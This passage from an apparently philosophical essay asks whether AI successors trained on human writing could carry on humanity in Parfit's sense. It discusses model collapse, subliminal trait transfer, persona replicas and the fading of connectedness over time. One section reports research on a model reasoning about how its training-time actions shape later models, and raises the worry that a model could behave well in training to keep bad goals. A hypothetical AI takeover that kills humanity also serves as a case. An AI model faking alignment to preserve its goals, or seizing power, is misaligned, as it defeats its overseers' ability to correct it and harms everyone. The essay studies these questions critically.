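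Rare material disappears first. Suppose one passage in 5,000 expresses an unusual opinion, and a perfect learner sees a sample of 1,000 passages. The probability that the opinion appears in none of them is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%. If it does not appear, the learner assigns it zero probability and never expresses it, so the next learner cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this idealized case, with samples of fixed size, repeated rounds eventually leave only one item. An opinion found in one of every ten passages is safe for a long time. Collapse therefore threatens distinctive connections, such as those to a small people or an eccentric thinker, well before it threatens what everybody knows.

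The experiment discards earlier data in every round, which developers need not do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that, in simple linear models, the error stays below a fixed limit if each generation's data are added to the earlier data, but grows without end if they replace them. Using ever larger amounts of purely artificial data only slows the growth, which suggests that the original human data make the difference. They can do so even as their share of the whole shrinks. If every generation adds as much text as there was human text at the start, the human share is a tenth after nine generations and continues to fall towards zero.

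Researchers still disagree about how far this result extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists despite mixing, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Position* (2025), which argues that "model collapse" does not mean what many people think, says a steady proportion of real data is enough to prevent collapse but may not be necessary. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), theorists have shown that mixing helps for a broad class of learning methods. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) agrees that enough human data can prevent collapse, but calculates that this takes more human data than earlier work implied.

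Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses it for an error that grows to infinity, while Shumailov and colleagues also use it for the early loss of rare material. A model could avoid collapse in the first sense and still lose many minority beliefs.

In practice, artificial text can be useful for training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights each. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten web pages and two thirds natural text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten pages on their own gave no such advantage, and machine-written textbooks on their own did clearly worse. The study covered a single round of training, so it provides little evidence about the effects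 of many successive rounds. Developers already train models partly on their own output. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the earlier model GLM-4.5 learned to act as an agent partly through repeated "self-distillation".

After AI successors replaced humans, there would be no new human writing, and the successors would have only what humans had left behind. If they kept training each generation on that writing, every generation would have a direct link to human authors. If they stopped, later generations would be linked to those authors only through earlier models, and the less common parts of the human inheritance would probably be lost first.

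### Traits that pass through numbers

Models can also pass on traits that the training data do not mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, as Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student" that starts from the same base model on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

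The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that restricts changes to a few directions, and not when training could change all of a model's weights freely. It was strongest with an intermediate number of directions. They concluded that LoRA was responsible. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the size of the training steps separately for each setting, and the peak at an intermediate number of directions disappeared. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat 3% of the time after unrestricted training and 87% of the time after training with the most restricted version of LoRA. Other ways of restraining the changes also strengthened the effect, and with far more data it appeared under unrestricted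 training too. LoRA therefore seems to be only one of several ways to produce the effect.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometrical explanation. Treat a model's weights as a point in space. The teacher lies a distance *e* from the base model in some direction *d*, which has length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student from the base model by a small step *s*. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

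|*s*|² − 2*e*(*s* · *d*).

If the step points even partly in the teacher's direction, *s* · *d* is positive, and for a small enough step the second term outweighs the first. The student therefore moves closer to the teacher, and so to the teacher's preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers. This probably also explains why the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, since the same direction may not have the same effect in a different network.

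This kind of transfer has limits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method had a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and failed for a complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". The acquired trait can also depend on trivial details. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained under a prompt naming it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. When the prompt called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%, lower than the 8.9% before training. A love of wolves would hardly be part of a person's character if it came and went with the name people called him.

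Still, this transfer is closer to the inheritance in Parfit's cases than most human teaching is. The student model has the trait because the teacher had it, without being given reasons or making a choice. But the trait began as one line in a prompt, so an unbroken chain of such transfers could carry nothing from human minds.

### Reasoning about later models

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes something that looks more like an intention across generations. Højmark and Newman, who work at the safety organization Apollo Research, were reading records of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model, when they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models through training. In some cases it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. In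 others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test scenarios did not mention training or future models.

A model that acts well now so that later versions will act well seems to form something like the quasi-intentions of Parfit's dividing man. If, as Højmark and Newman think, the goals it appeared to be protecting were goals it believed its developers had, it would even be extending a human intention.

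The comparison is weaker than it might seem, because Højmark and Newman describe only the forming of the intention, not a later model carrying it out. The "future model" may also be the same model after a further adjustment of its weights, in which case GLM-5.3 is more like a man who refuses a first cigarette because he knows how habits form. Højmark and Newman suspect that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and the pursuit of reward during reinforcement learning, which would make it an unplanned product of training. It worries them because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals.

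A company can shape later models without any model intending it. Forethought argues that the behaviour companies choose for present models will, by default, strongly influence more powerful later ones. If so, a document meant to last a few months could have effects for much longer.

### Replicas of one person

A digital replica is meant to take as much as possible from one person, whereas a general model takes a little from each of millions. Karpus and Strasser give several examples of replicas, including a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made from her conversations with a friend who had died. In another, Strasser and colleagues adapted the language model GPT-3 to the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. They asked Dennett and the chatbot the same philosophical questions. Even experts had difficulty picking out Dennett's answers, and people who were not philosophers did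 no better than chance.

Karpus and Strasser ask what Parfit's view implies about such replicas. They think a replica that retained someone's whole psychology would extend nearly all of that person, but they regard such a replica as about as remote a possibility as teleportation. They also discuss a "zombie" replica, which has no conscious states but uses information about a person's beliefs and preferences to act as he would. If psychological connectedness requires consciousness, this replica continues nothing of the person. If it does not, the replica continues at least a "sliver" of him, meaning some connections but too few for him to survive.

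A replica could also pass slivers on to other people. If someone comes to share Dennett's view of free will after talking to the chatbot, she has taken a belief from him, as she might have from one of his books. Karpus and Strasser require that she sincerely adopt the belief and that it come from him, directly or indirectly. If she reacted against it instead, he would have influenced her without living on in her. They think the chatbot's makers can give it much more information about the person than a book contains, but because it generates its own wording, it may misrepresent him in ways that a book would not.

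They admit that this may sound absurd, since it seems to imply that parts of Jesus continue to exist in his followers. One could avoid this implication by requiring consciousness, or the ability to form beliefs and intentions autonomously. One could also accept it but insist that these parts are only slivers of a person. The last reply is reasonable, but it gives up most of the comfort that the idea might have offered, because a few beliefs in a chatbot would then fall far short of survival, as a few in a reader's mind do.

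The Dennett experiment shows that a model can reproduce one person's distinctive opinions well enough to fool people who know his work. But it tested his published views on philosophical topics, where his text was richest. It did not test whether the chatbot had his private memories or his plans for the following week, and his books could have supplied few of either. Dennett called such replicas counterfeits. The researchers deleted the chatbot after his death in 2024, as they had agreed with him.

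### Strong, weak and absent links

The links differ a good deal depending on who or what is at each end:

| | From people in general to a language model | From one model to another with the same base | From one person to a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Strong for recorded facts; no sign of remembered experience | Strong for facts | Strong for what the person recorded; no sign of remembered experience |
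| Belief | Strong overall, but tilted towards some countries and groups | Strong | Strong on topics the person wrote about |
| Intention | Weak: mainly developers' aims for the model's behaviour | Uncertain: GLM-5.3's reasoning is only a candidate | Weak or absent |
| Character | Weak: general manner, with little from any one person | Often strong, though some traits depend on the prompt | Moderate: style and opinions |

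The strongest psychological connections are between related models. A model and its fine-tuned successor start with the same weights and may have far more in common than a mother and daughter do. If we count a model's states as Parfit counts a person's, such a pair could easily be strongly connected, and a long series of them could be psychologically continuous. But the step from any individual human to the first model is the weakest in the series, and strong connections between later models cannot make up for it.

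## Whether it matters how the inheritance comes about

Nobody raises a language model, and beliefs pass to it from the writers of its training text without a living brain to carry them. Premise 4 of the extended argument is that neither fact matters in itself. Parfit defended part of this premise for persons when he asked what must cause someone's later memories and plans for them to continue earlier ones.

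### Normal, reliable and unreliable causes

Parfit distinguished three versions of the psychological criterion of identity. The narrow version requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, which for people includes the continued existence of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest version allows any cause. The traveller's Replica is therefore somebody else on the narrow version. He is the traveller on the wide version if the machines work reliably. If they usually failed and happened to work this time, he would be the traveller only on the widest version.

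Of these versions, Parfit chose the one that allows any cause as his account of what matters. He thought we need not choose between them as accounts of identity, since identity is not what matters. He compares the Replica to a blind person who receives artificial eyes, which send the optic nerve the same signals that natural eyes would. She can find her way around and enjoy a view as well as anyone, so what she has is as good as seeing, even if someone insists that really seeing requires the normal cause.

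Parfit deals with reliability in a similar way. He thinks the effect is what matters. Suppose a treatment does nothing for most patients but completely cures a few. Before treatment, patients have good reason to prefer something more dependable, but the few it cures are as healthy as if it had cured everyone. Likewise, the traveller should avoid a Replicator that usually fails, but if he uses it and it works, he has lost nothing.

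A critic could reply that a cure is all a patient wants from a treatment, whereas in survival we want the brain itself to last. Parfit asks why we should single out the brain when we would accept a new kidney. The obvious answer is that the brain carries memory and character, which is a reason to value it as a means of preserving them. He also imagines a surgeon who replaces all the parts of a man's brain with exact duplicates. In one version, the surgeon replaces a hundredth of the brain at a time, so the same brain arguably exists throughout. In the other, he removes all the parts before inserting any duplicates. The man ends up with the same new parts either way, and it is hard to believe that the order of the steps decides whether he lives. Parfit allows that someone might care a little about keeping his original brain, as he might prefer his own wedding ring to a perfect copy.

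The philosopher Max More (2014) adds in *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* that the surgeon might have had a heart attack after removing the last piece, or decided that the patient was too wicked to save. If she finishes the operation, the patient has survived, however uncertain his survival was beforehand.

### Why resemblance is not enough

More argues that "any cause" should not include coincidence, using cases about the philosopher Francis Bacon, who died in 1626. In one, people in the twenty-fourth century work out exactly what Bacon's mind was like by tracing causes back through time, and give that mind a living body. They could easily have chosen not to, so the cause is neither normal nor reliable. More still thinks that Bacon has survived, because they based the new man on what Bacon was like. In another case, beings in the remote future create every possible person, and one of them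 happens to match Bacon. In a third, a man exactly like Bacon appears outside Los Angeles City Hall through a random quantum event. More denies that Bacon has survived as either of these men, because he had no part in producing them.

The causal link must also be of a relevant kind. Suppose every possible person is created, and one who happens to be like Bacon finds something the real Bacon wrote and carries out an intention expressed in it. This connects the two men, but it does not explain why the later one exists or why he is like the earlier one. According to More, the link must explain both.

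In *Personal identity and causality*, Kolak and Martin (1987) argue that people could persist without any causal link between their earlier and later stages. More describes one of their examples, in which scientists discover that the universe flickers on and off. In each gap, a cosmic device generates sequences at random and keeps only those that fit what came before. Kolak and Martin think we would still regard ourselves as persisting people. More replies that the device selects each new state because it fits the previous one, so a causal link remains. Without that link, no decision could affect what anyone later did, and no experience could affect what anyone later remembered. More thinks there would then be no persons. Scott Campbell has also defended a version of Parfit's approach without a causal requirement, and Brueckner and Buford (2013) criticize that version in *Against Psychological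 Sequentialism*.

This shows that agents need causal links, but a dying man might still wonder why he should not take comfort in a perfect double who arises by chance. One reason is that such doubles may be very common. If the universe is infinite, it probably contains civilizations exactly like ours, some of which ended long before ours began. If resemblance were enough, humanity would survive whatever we did, and people who fear extinction could stop worrying without learning anything about Earth's future, which few of them would accept.

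### Neurons and silicon

The surgeon's duplicates and the Replica are made of living cells. To extend the argument to machines, More relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it produces. On this view, an alien or a computer could believe that a stove is hot. If surgeons gradually replaced a woman's neurons with artificial parts that did the same work, she would keep her beliefs and plans.

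Functionalism is more plausible for beliefs and plans than for experiences, since it seems possible that a machine could do everything that pain makes people do without feeling anything. Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience could therefore accept that our beliefs might continue in AI successors but deny that the successors would remember a flood from the inside. More also notes that functionalism is an account of when two states are of the same type, and leaves open whether one continues the other after a break in space and time. Two strangers can both believe that a stove is hot without either belief continuing the other. So even if AI systems can share our beliefs, we still have to ask whether they got them from us in the right way.

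### What is normal for humanity

On the narrow version, a person survives only if enough of her brain does. Humanity has no such lasting part, because every human brain dies within about a century. The closest equivalent is probably giving birth to children, bringing them up and teaching them. If birth is essential, AI successors can never continue humanity, however people raise them. But adopted children carry on their parents' way of life as well as other children do, so someone who cares about psychological links should probably focus on upbringing rather than birth.

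What counts as normal also changes. More asks whether "normal" means normal now, until now, or over all of time, and points out that good vision once required good natural eyes but now often depends on glasses. For most of human history, children learned by watching and listening to the people around them. Compulsory schooling for whole nations became common only in the nineteenth century. If people routinely train AI systems for the next two hundred years, that will be normal too. It would be odd if the same kind of training failed to continue humanity today but succeeded in 2226 because it had become normal.

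Developers choose the text they train a model on, and parents and schools choose much of what a child hears, but training differs from upbringing in two ways. A child learns a great deal from a few people who know her and talk to her, while a model learns from millions of people, most of whom never imagined it. A child can also look for other views, perhaps by reading books at a friend's house that her parents keep from her, whereas a model in its first stage of training learns only from the text its developers have left in.

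Parents praise and scold, much as developers reward some answers over others. But a child can ask what she did wrong, and what she learns depends partly on whether she understands why it was wrong. Training adjusts a model's weights whether or not the model would agree with the change. This might matter on Parfit's narrow version, because he says that a radical change of character preserves continuity if it comes from a person's own efforts, from growing older or from experience, but not if it is unwanted and comes from direct tampering with the brain. Reinforcement learning looks rather like tampering, but a neural network normally learns by having its weights adjusted, so the comparison with brains may not be fair.

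Pupils also have some say in what they accept. A teenager may argue with her teacher about politics and remain unconvinced, whereas a model starts training with no views by which to judge the text. But a newborn has no views either, and nobody chooses a first language. Training therefore differs most from the later part of an education.

Relation R does not depend on the successor having a say in what it inherits. Lefty wakes up with the patient's plans without having chosen them, so someone who prefers teaching because it leaves room for the learner's judgement must value something other than Relation R.

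### Five successors with the same beliefs

More keeps Bacon's mind the same and varies how it comes back. We can do something similar for humanity, though More does not. Suppose humans no longer exist and AI successors do. The following cases differ only in how the successors originated. In each case, they have the same hardware, beliefs, aims and character, and enough in common with us to satisfy any reasonable standard.

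- **Raised by humans:** Human families bring the successors up over many years, teaching them and arguing with them.
- **Trained on text:** Developers train them on human writing.
- **Trained after a takeover:** An AI system seizes power and kills its makers, along with everyone else. It then trains the successors on human writing.
- **Built by aliens:** Humans die out in a natural disaster. A million years later, aliens find an archive of human writing and build the successors from it.
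- **Alike by coincidence:** The successors arise in a distant galaxy, and nothing human has ever had any effect on them.

Whether they continue humanity depends on the version of the causal condition:

| Successors | Normal cause | Any reliable cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by humans | Yes, if upbringing is enough without birth | Yes | Yes |
| Trained on text | No, unless training comes to count as normal | Yes, if training dependably passes on the same content | Yes |
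| Trained after a takeover | No | Depends on how settled the system's aims were | Yes |
| Built by aliens | No | No | Yes |
| Alike by coincidence | No | No | No |

Under the normal-cause version, the successors that result from the takeover do not continue humanity, which may appeal to someone horrified by the takeover. But peacefully trained successors usually wouldn't continue humanity under this version either. Violence also doesn't by itself rule out a normal cause, because it has often been part of how humans pass on their beliefs. When Charlemagne conquered the Saxons in the eighth century, he made refusing baptism punishable by death. Later generations of Saxons learned Christianity from their parents and priests in the ordinary way, and many believed it sincerely.

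Requiring a reliable cause leads to a stranger result. If the system that killed everyone firmly aimed to preserve human thought, the training it gave its successors might be as reliable as a good school, and they would continue humanity, but they would not if it had trained them on a whim. The system's determination seems irrelevant to what we should think of the successors.

More says that a process becomes less reliable each time it depends on somebody's decision. This counts against the aliens' inheritance, which depended on their taking an interest in the archive. But human traditions often depend on such decisions too. Almost all of Catullus's poems survived through a single manuscript that turned up in Verona around 1300. Nobody thinks his readers have less of Catullus because the poems were nearly lost, which supports Parfit's view that the reliability of a process matters only beforehand.

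If Relation R can have any cause, the alien-built successors continue humanity as fully as the ones humans raised. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the aliens' work seems more like a museum reconstruction than a continuation of human life. The million-year gap may explain some of this reaction, though More compares Bacon's return after seven centuries to waking from a very long coma. People may also be reacting to the fact that a real archive would leave out most of what people know and care about. That is a good reason to doubt that aliens could ever build such successors, but it doesn't count against the ones in the example, who are assumed to have everything the human-raised successors have.

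### Whether the route decides continuity

People can object to how an inheritance comes about because it breaks continuity, or because it wrongs somebody even though continuity holds. More illustrates the second objection with a society where, once a year, people enter a machine that scans and destroys them, then rebuilds them with younger bodies. A sect controls the machine, and after each scan it decides whether the person is a good enough citizen to rebuild. Those who come out have survived just as they would have if the machine had been automatic, but the sect has still done something terrible.

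Gustafsson gives the best argument that the route can break continuity. The argument starts with a man who has taken one of Parfit's sleeping pills and is still awake during the half hour that he will forget. If continuity consists in chains of memory that run forward in time, no chain connects him to the man who will wake up tomorrow. He should then be no more troubled if he learns that the pill is a deadly poison, which is absurd. One could answer that his state of mind in that half hour still has some causal influence on his state of mind tomorrow, but then trivial causal links might be enough for continuity. Gustafsson thinks that excluding them requires restricting what kind of cause counts, and concludes that any plausible account of psychological continuity must require a continuous brain.

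If this is right, premise 4 loses its support from Parfit. But we cannot apply the same restriction to humanity, because no brain passes from mother to daughter, so every generation would be a break. We could instead require a living community whose older and newer members know and learn from one another. Successors raised by humans would meet this requirement, and trained ones might if they worked alongside humans for long enough. The aliens' successors would not meet it, which would explain why they seem like a reconstruction. The requirement would also exclude Roman farmers who had taken some advice from a Carthaginian book.

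Parfit would presumably ask why a living community matters, apart from what it passes on. One answer is that people value taking part in it, just as friends value their conversations and not only the information they exchange. This is a good reason to want the community to last, but it less clearly shows that successors from outside it fail to continue humanity if they have everything the community would have given them.

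Another reason to care about the route, which More mentions, is that when a friend has changed completely in ten years, we want to know how it happened. If she developed gradually, we have no doubt that she is the same person, but we may doubt it if someone destroyed her personality and implanted another. However, these two routes differ in more than their cause, because gradual development leaves a chain of closely connected stages and implantation does not. The five successors all have the same content, so they do not differ in this way.

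We should also be careful about treating an abrupt change as a break in continuity. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, contrasts St Paul, who converted suddenly on the road to Damascus, with someone who becomes just as different from her earlier self through many smaller changes. If the largest single change determined how continuous a life was, her life would be more continuous than Paul's. Steuwer finds this implausible and concludes that continuity either holds or does not. A takeover would be abrupt in another way, since it would end every human life at once but leave most human writing intact.

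### Consent, violence and endorsement

Steuwer also separates two meanings of "what matters". We can care whether something happens without it being the basis of our concern afterwards. Many people dread Alzheimer's disease, but they would still be horrified to learn that someone would torture them after they developed it. Parents want their children to succeed, but they don't stop loving them if they fail. Similarly, someone could care enormously whether AI successors come about peacefully and still think the successors would continue humanity either way.

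The takeover is wrong whatever the successors inherit. If Parfit is right about the Replica, forcing an unwilling man into the teletransporter is more like kidnapping than murder, because his life carries on against his will on Mars. But the victims of the takeover do not wake up anywhere. Even if humanity continues through successors who hold many of the victims' beliefs, each victim has lost as much as anyone who is murdered.

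The successors are innocent, since they did not exist when the killing took place. They have the same values as peacefully trained successors, so they would presumably condemn it. This is a good reason not to blame them or wish them ill, just as no one should blame the great-grandchildren of baptised Saxons for what Charlemagne did. But people deciding how to develop AI can still prevent the killing, and the successors' innocence is no reason to allow it.

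Consent would remove this objection. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and to leave the world to AI systems they had raised, replacement could take place without violence. But billions of people would be unlikely to all agree, and a majority that stopped the rest from having children would wrong them. Consent also matters for training, since most authors whose work was used never agreed to it. However, continuity does not depend on their agreement. Students who adopt Plato's ideas from a school textbook still get them from him, even though he never agreed to appear in it.

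The last moral consideration is whether each generation can endorse what it inherits. People revise the values their parents pass on. For example, many people who grew up in slaveholding societies came to reject slavery. Values that have been through this kind of scrutiny seem to have a better claim on later generations than values chosen by a few employees of an AI company.

All five successors have the same beliefs, so they all endorse their values with the same conviction. If some endorsements count for more than others, it must be because of how the successors came to give them. Perhaps the successors had to be free to reject the values, without anyone retraining them until they agreed. Successors whose developers corrected every disagreement would do badly on that test, as would children brought up in a sect that shuts out all other views. But aliens could meet the requirement as easily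 as human parents, if they let the successors dispute what is in the archive.

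## How connectedness fades over long periods

The five imaginary successors all held our beliefs in full, but real successors, whether human or artificial, would keep less of what we think and care about as time passed. Parfit thought connectedness was more important than continuity, so anyone who applies Relation R to humanity has to ask how many direct links would be left after a thousand or a million years.

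### Beings who live for ever

Parfit raised the question for single lives in 1971 by imagining beings whose bodies last forever but slowly change in appearance. Unlike his other imaginary beings, they don't divide or fuse. Their minds change as ours do, so an unbroken chain of direct connections joins any two stages of such a life, but stages far enough apart have no direct connections to each other.

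Because the chain never breaks, these beings have a reason to call themselves immortal, but Parfit thinks another description would serve them better. When a woman tells us "I spent two years by the sea", we assume that she remembers some of it and that her character was similar then. If an everlasting being says the same thing, the two years might lie 40,000 years in the past, so his listeners could not assume either of these things, and the word "I" would tell them very little.

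Parfit suggests that they speak of successive selves. They would use "I" where the connections are strongest. After a marked change of character or loss of memory, they would say "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self". Where no direct links remain, they would speak only of an "ancestral self". Speakers could draw these lines in different places without contradicting each other. They would have to agree only on whether the chain of continuity holds.

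Parfit thought that we could also describe our own lives in terms of successive selves. He found a precedent in Proust, who wrote that people in love cannot act as fit predecessors of the people they will be when they are no longer in love. Proust still believed that one person was both of these selves, whereas Parfit proposed that there is no underlying person who is both.

The philosopher John Perry took successive selves to be a new kind of object. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, answered that they are no more a kind of object than "Medieval England" is. Continuity unites the whole series of selves, as it unites a person, and connectedness distinguishes each self within the series. So we could describe ice-age humanity as an earlier self of ours, and perhaps AI successors as a later one, but these descriptions could only be more or less apt and could not show that anything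 important had survived.

The everlasting beings are also relevant to the individual reading. Someone who uploaded her mind and lived for a million years would be like them, and whoever existed at the end might have no memories, plans or traits that came directly from the person who uploaded.

### Methuselah

In the 1970s, the American philosopher David Lewis went further. He wanted a theory on which the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, literally becomes a different person after about a century and a half. Lewis wrote that for Methuselah "the fading out of personal identity looms large as a fact of ...". In *Personal Identity*, Noonan describes a Methuselah who at 900 has none of the ambitions, interests, memories or character traits he had at 24.

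Lewis's definition of a person has this result. Gilmore explains in *Homunculi are people too!* that Lewis treats a life as a series of very brief stages. He defines a person as a collection of stages in which each stage is directly connected to all the others, and which is not part of any larger collection of this kind. Without the last condition, the stages of Abraham Lincoln's life in the 1850s would together count as a person in addition to Lincoln himself.

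For simplicity, Lewis assumes that two of Methuselah's stages are connected if and only if they are no more than 137 years apart. Methuselah's whole life does not count as one person, because its first and last stages are unconnected, but any stretch of exactly 137 years does. One person runs from his birth to his 137th birthday, another from his first birthday to his 138th, and so on. Since a stretch can begin at any moment in the first 832 years, there are infinitely many persons. Lewis softens this result by letting us count overlapping persons by a looser relation than identity, so we can still say there is one man in the room.

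Noonan shows that the overlap does not depend on a sharp limit. Suppose that for any two consecutive years, one person is present in both, but that nobody is present in both the first year and the 900th. Anyone present in the first year must then cease to exist at some point, say at the end of year 400. But somebody is present in both year 400 and year 401, and he cannot be the person who ceased to exist. So in year 400 there were two persons in the same place, thinking the same thoughts.

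It is hard to accept that, with Lewis's 137-year limit, somebody ceases to exist at every moment after Methuselah's 137th birthday, even though Methuselah goes on living. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) points out that the standard psychological theory does not require connectedness for survival, and argues that Lewis's view leads to absurdities. Gilmore finds a separate fault in Lewis's definition of a person. If a woman were part of a much larger conscious being, such as a nation with a mind of its own, the definition would imply that she was not a person, because a larger connected collection would contain her. He repairs the definition by requiring only that no further stages could be added to hers.

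Parfit did not accept Lewis's view either. He pointed out that "he will be a different person" usually means only that someone will have changed. He thought it could be literally true only if continuity broke, and it never breaks in Methuselah's life. On this view Methuselah is one person for all 969 years, although there is very little psychological connectedness, which Parfit thought most important, between the young man and the old one.

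Noonan suggests that a nation might resemble Methuselah if its language, culture and customs gradually became radically different over a thousand years. If we applied Lewis's definition to humanity, each "humanity" would last only as long as the direct links did. These humanities would be ending all the time, with no more deaths than usual. Nobody regards this as extinction or tries to prevent it, so people who want humanity to survive presumably want something else.

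### The levelling argument

Fading seems to remove one advantage that human descendants have over AI successors. Parfit and Lewis wrote about persons and did not draw this conclusion, but one can construct an argument for it from Parfit's claims:

1. Connectedness matters more than continuity.
2. Humans living a million years from now would have almost no direct links with us.
3. AI successors living then would have almost no direct links with us either.
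4. Therefore, in the respect that matters more, remote humans would have no significant advantage over remote AI successors.

We might call this the levelling argument. How soon the levelling happens depends on how we measure connectedness. If we compare pairs of people, as Parfit's definition does, human descendants have hardly any advantage over AI successors to begin with, since even a mother and daughter are not strongly connected. The argument is more interesting if we measure the share of our beliefs, skills and projects that somebody still has because we had them.

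On that measure, premise 2 is plausible because small losses compound over many generations. With a new generation every 25 years, a million years contains 40,000 generations. To keep half of its links for that long, a human line could lose only about one link in 58,000 per generation. If it lost one in a thousand, almost none would remain.

### A worked example

Over shorter periods, an AI line might overtake a human one. In this invented example, each step is the same length for both lines, say a century. The human line keeps 90% of its remaining links at every step, so its share after *n* steps is 0.9^*n*. The AI line loses half of the links at the start, when AI systems take over from humans, but then keeps 99% at every step, so its share is 0.5 × 0.99^*n*. In another version, 20% of the human links never fade, and the human share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^*n*.

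| Steps | Human line | Human line if 20% never fades | AI line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 54.4% | 46.1% |
| 12 | 28.2% | 42.6% | 44.3% |
| 44 | 0.97% | 20.8% | 32.1% |
| 91 | under 0.01% | 20.01% | 20.03% |
| 92 | under 0.01% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| 500 | 0% | 20.0% | 0.3% |

If no links are permanent, the human line falls below half after 7 steps and below 1% after 44. The AI line overtakes it at step 8 and stays ahead, though both eventually approach zero. If 20% of the human links never fade, the AI line leads only from step 12 to step 91.

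When neither line has permanent links, there is a general rule. Let *a* be the share that survives the handover to AI, *s* the share that the AI line keeps at each later step, and *r* the share that the human line keeps. If *s* is greater than *r*, the AI line is ahead once

*n* > ln(1/*a*) / ln(*s*/*r*).

With the numbers above, this is 0.693/0.0953, or about 7.3, so the AI line has more of the original links from step 8 onward. If only 1% of the links survived the handover, the AI line would not have more until step 49, when each line would have about 0.6% of the original links. If the AI line kept less than 90% of its links per step, it would never have more.

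Keeping 99% of psychological links per century could be difficult in an AI line. Developers now replace their models within months or a few years. If a new model took over every year, each would have to pass on all but about one link in 10,000. Computers can copy a model's weights perfectly, so an AI line could in principle lose nothing, but only if nobody wanted the next system to be different.

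The example gives the permanent links only to humans. If the AI line's initial 50% includes all of the permanent 20%, and the AI line keeps it, then the AI line is more connected than the human line from step 11 onwards. So the result depends on what the permanent links are and whether AI systems could keep them as well as humans could.

Everyday facts, such as the fact that fire burns, would not favour either human descendants or AI successors. AI systems could easily retain them. Anyone who lost them would soon rediscover them, but a rediscovered belief is not a link to us.

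Human feelings seem a better candidate for something only the human line would keep. People 100,000 years ago presumably grieved for their dead and feared heights, and our distant descendants may do so too, if their biology stays much the same. But a girl and her mother both fear heights because of genes the mother passed on, not because the mother's fear caused her daughter's. Sharing those genes does not make them psychologically continuous, so what lasts longest in the human line may be a resemblance rather than a psychological connection. That resemblance could still be worth preserving, but for reasons other than Relation R.

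### Words and stories

No one knows what share of a people's beliefs survives for a century, but linguists have tried to measure how quickly languages replace their words. In the early 1950s, the linguist Morris Swadesh proposed that the most basic vocabulary changes at a steady rate. He listed meanings for which nearly every language has a word, such as "hand", "water" and "two", and estimated that a language keeps about 86% of a hundred such words over a thousand years. At that rate, a language would replace half of them in about 4,600 years and 99% in about 30,500.

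Most linguists now reject a constant rate of word replacement. In 1962, Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt calculated that Icelandic had lost only about 4% of its basic words per thousand years, while literary Norwegian, which also has its roots in Old Norse, had lost about 20%. Individual words vary even more. In 2007, Mark Pagel and colleagues compared 200 meanings across 87 Indo-European languages and estimated how long a word takes to have an even chance of being replaced. Their estimates ranged from about 750 years to more than 10,000. Frequently used words tend to last longest.

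When some things fade much faster than others, the total falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose that half of a people's beliefs have a half-life of 750 years and the other half a half-life of 10,000 years. About 44% would remain after 3,000 years, nearly all of them the slow-fading kind, and 25% would remain after 10,000 years. These would also disappear over a million years, which is a hundred of the longer half-lives, though an observer might think they were permanent.

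Changes in vocabulary are an imperfect guide to changes in belief. English speakers replaced "hound" with "dog" as the ordinary word without forgetting anything about dogs, and they kept the word "sun" while changing their minds about what the sun is. Writing may also make past rates of loss a poor guide to future ones, but it should slow the losses of both humans and AI systems, since both can read.

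Some stories may be older than writing. In 2016, the geographer Patrick Nunn and the linguist Nicholas Reid compiled Aboriginal stories from 21 places around the Australian coast that describe the sea covering dry land. The seas that rose after the last ice age reached roughly their present level about 7,000 years ago, so Nunn and Reid concluded that the stories had lasted at least that long. That is about 280 generations. For a story to have a 50% chance of surviving that many, each generation would need about a 99.75% chance of passing it on.

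There are several reasons for doubt. People who live beside a shallow bay might guess that it was once land and be right by luck. Some geologists think that Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne, largely dried out again between about 2,800 and 1,000 years ago, so a story about people hunting there could be much younger than 7,000 years. Nobody wrote the stories down before Europeans arrived, so researchers can't compare them with earlier versions. The historian David Henige objected to claims about very old oral traditions in general, because no evidence could disprove them.

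If the dating is correct, a few links can last much longer than most historians expected. But these are the stories that survived, and we do not know how many others people forgot. Even 7,000 years is less than 1% of a million years. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for beliefs and projects, although nobody can give a reliable rate of fading.

### Whether levelling helps the case for AI successors

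One reply is that continuity does not fade, because it requires only enough direct links between neighbours in the chain. A human line that keeps 90% of its links at each step always meets this requirement, so we would be fully continuous with humans a million years from now.

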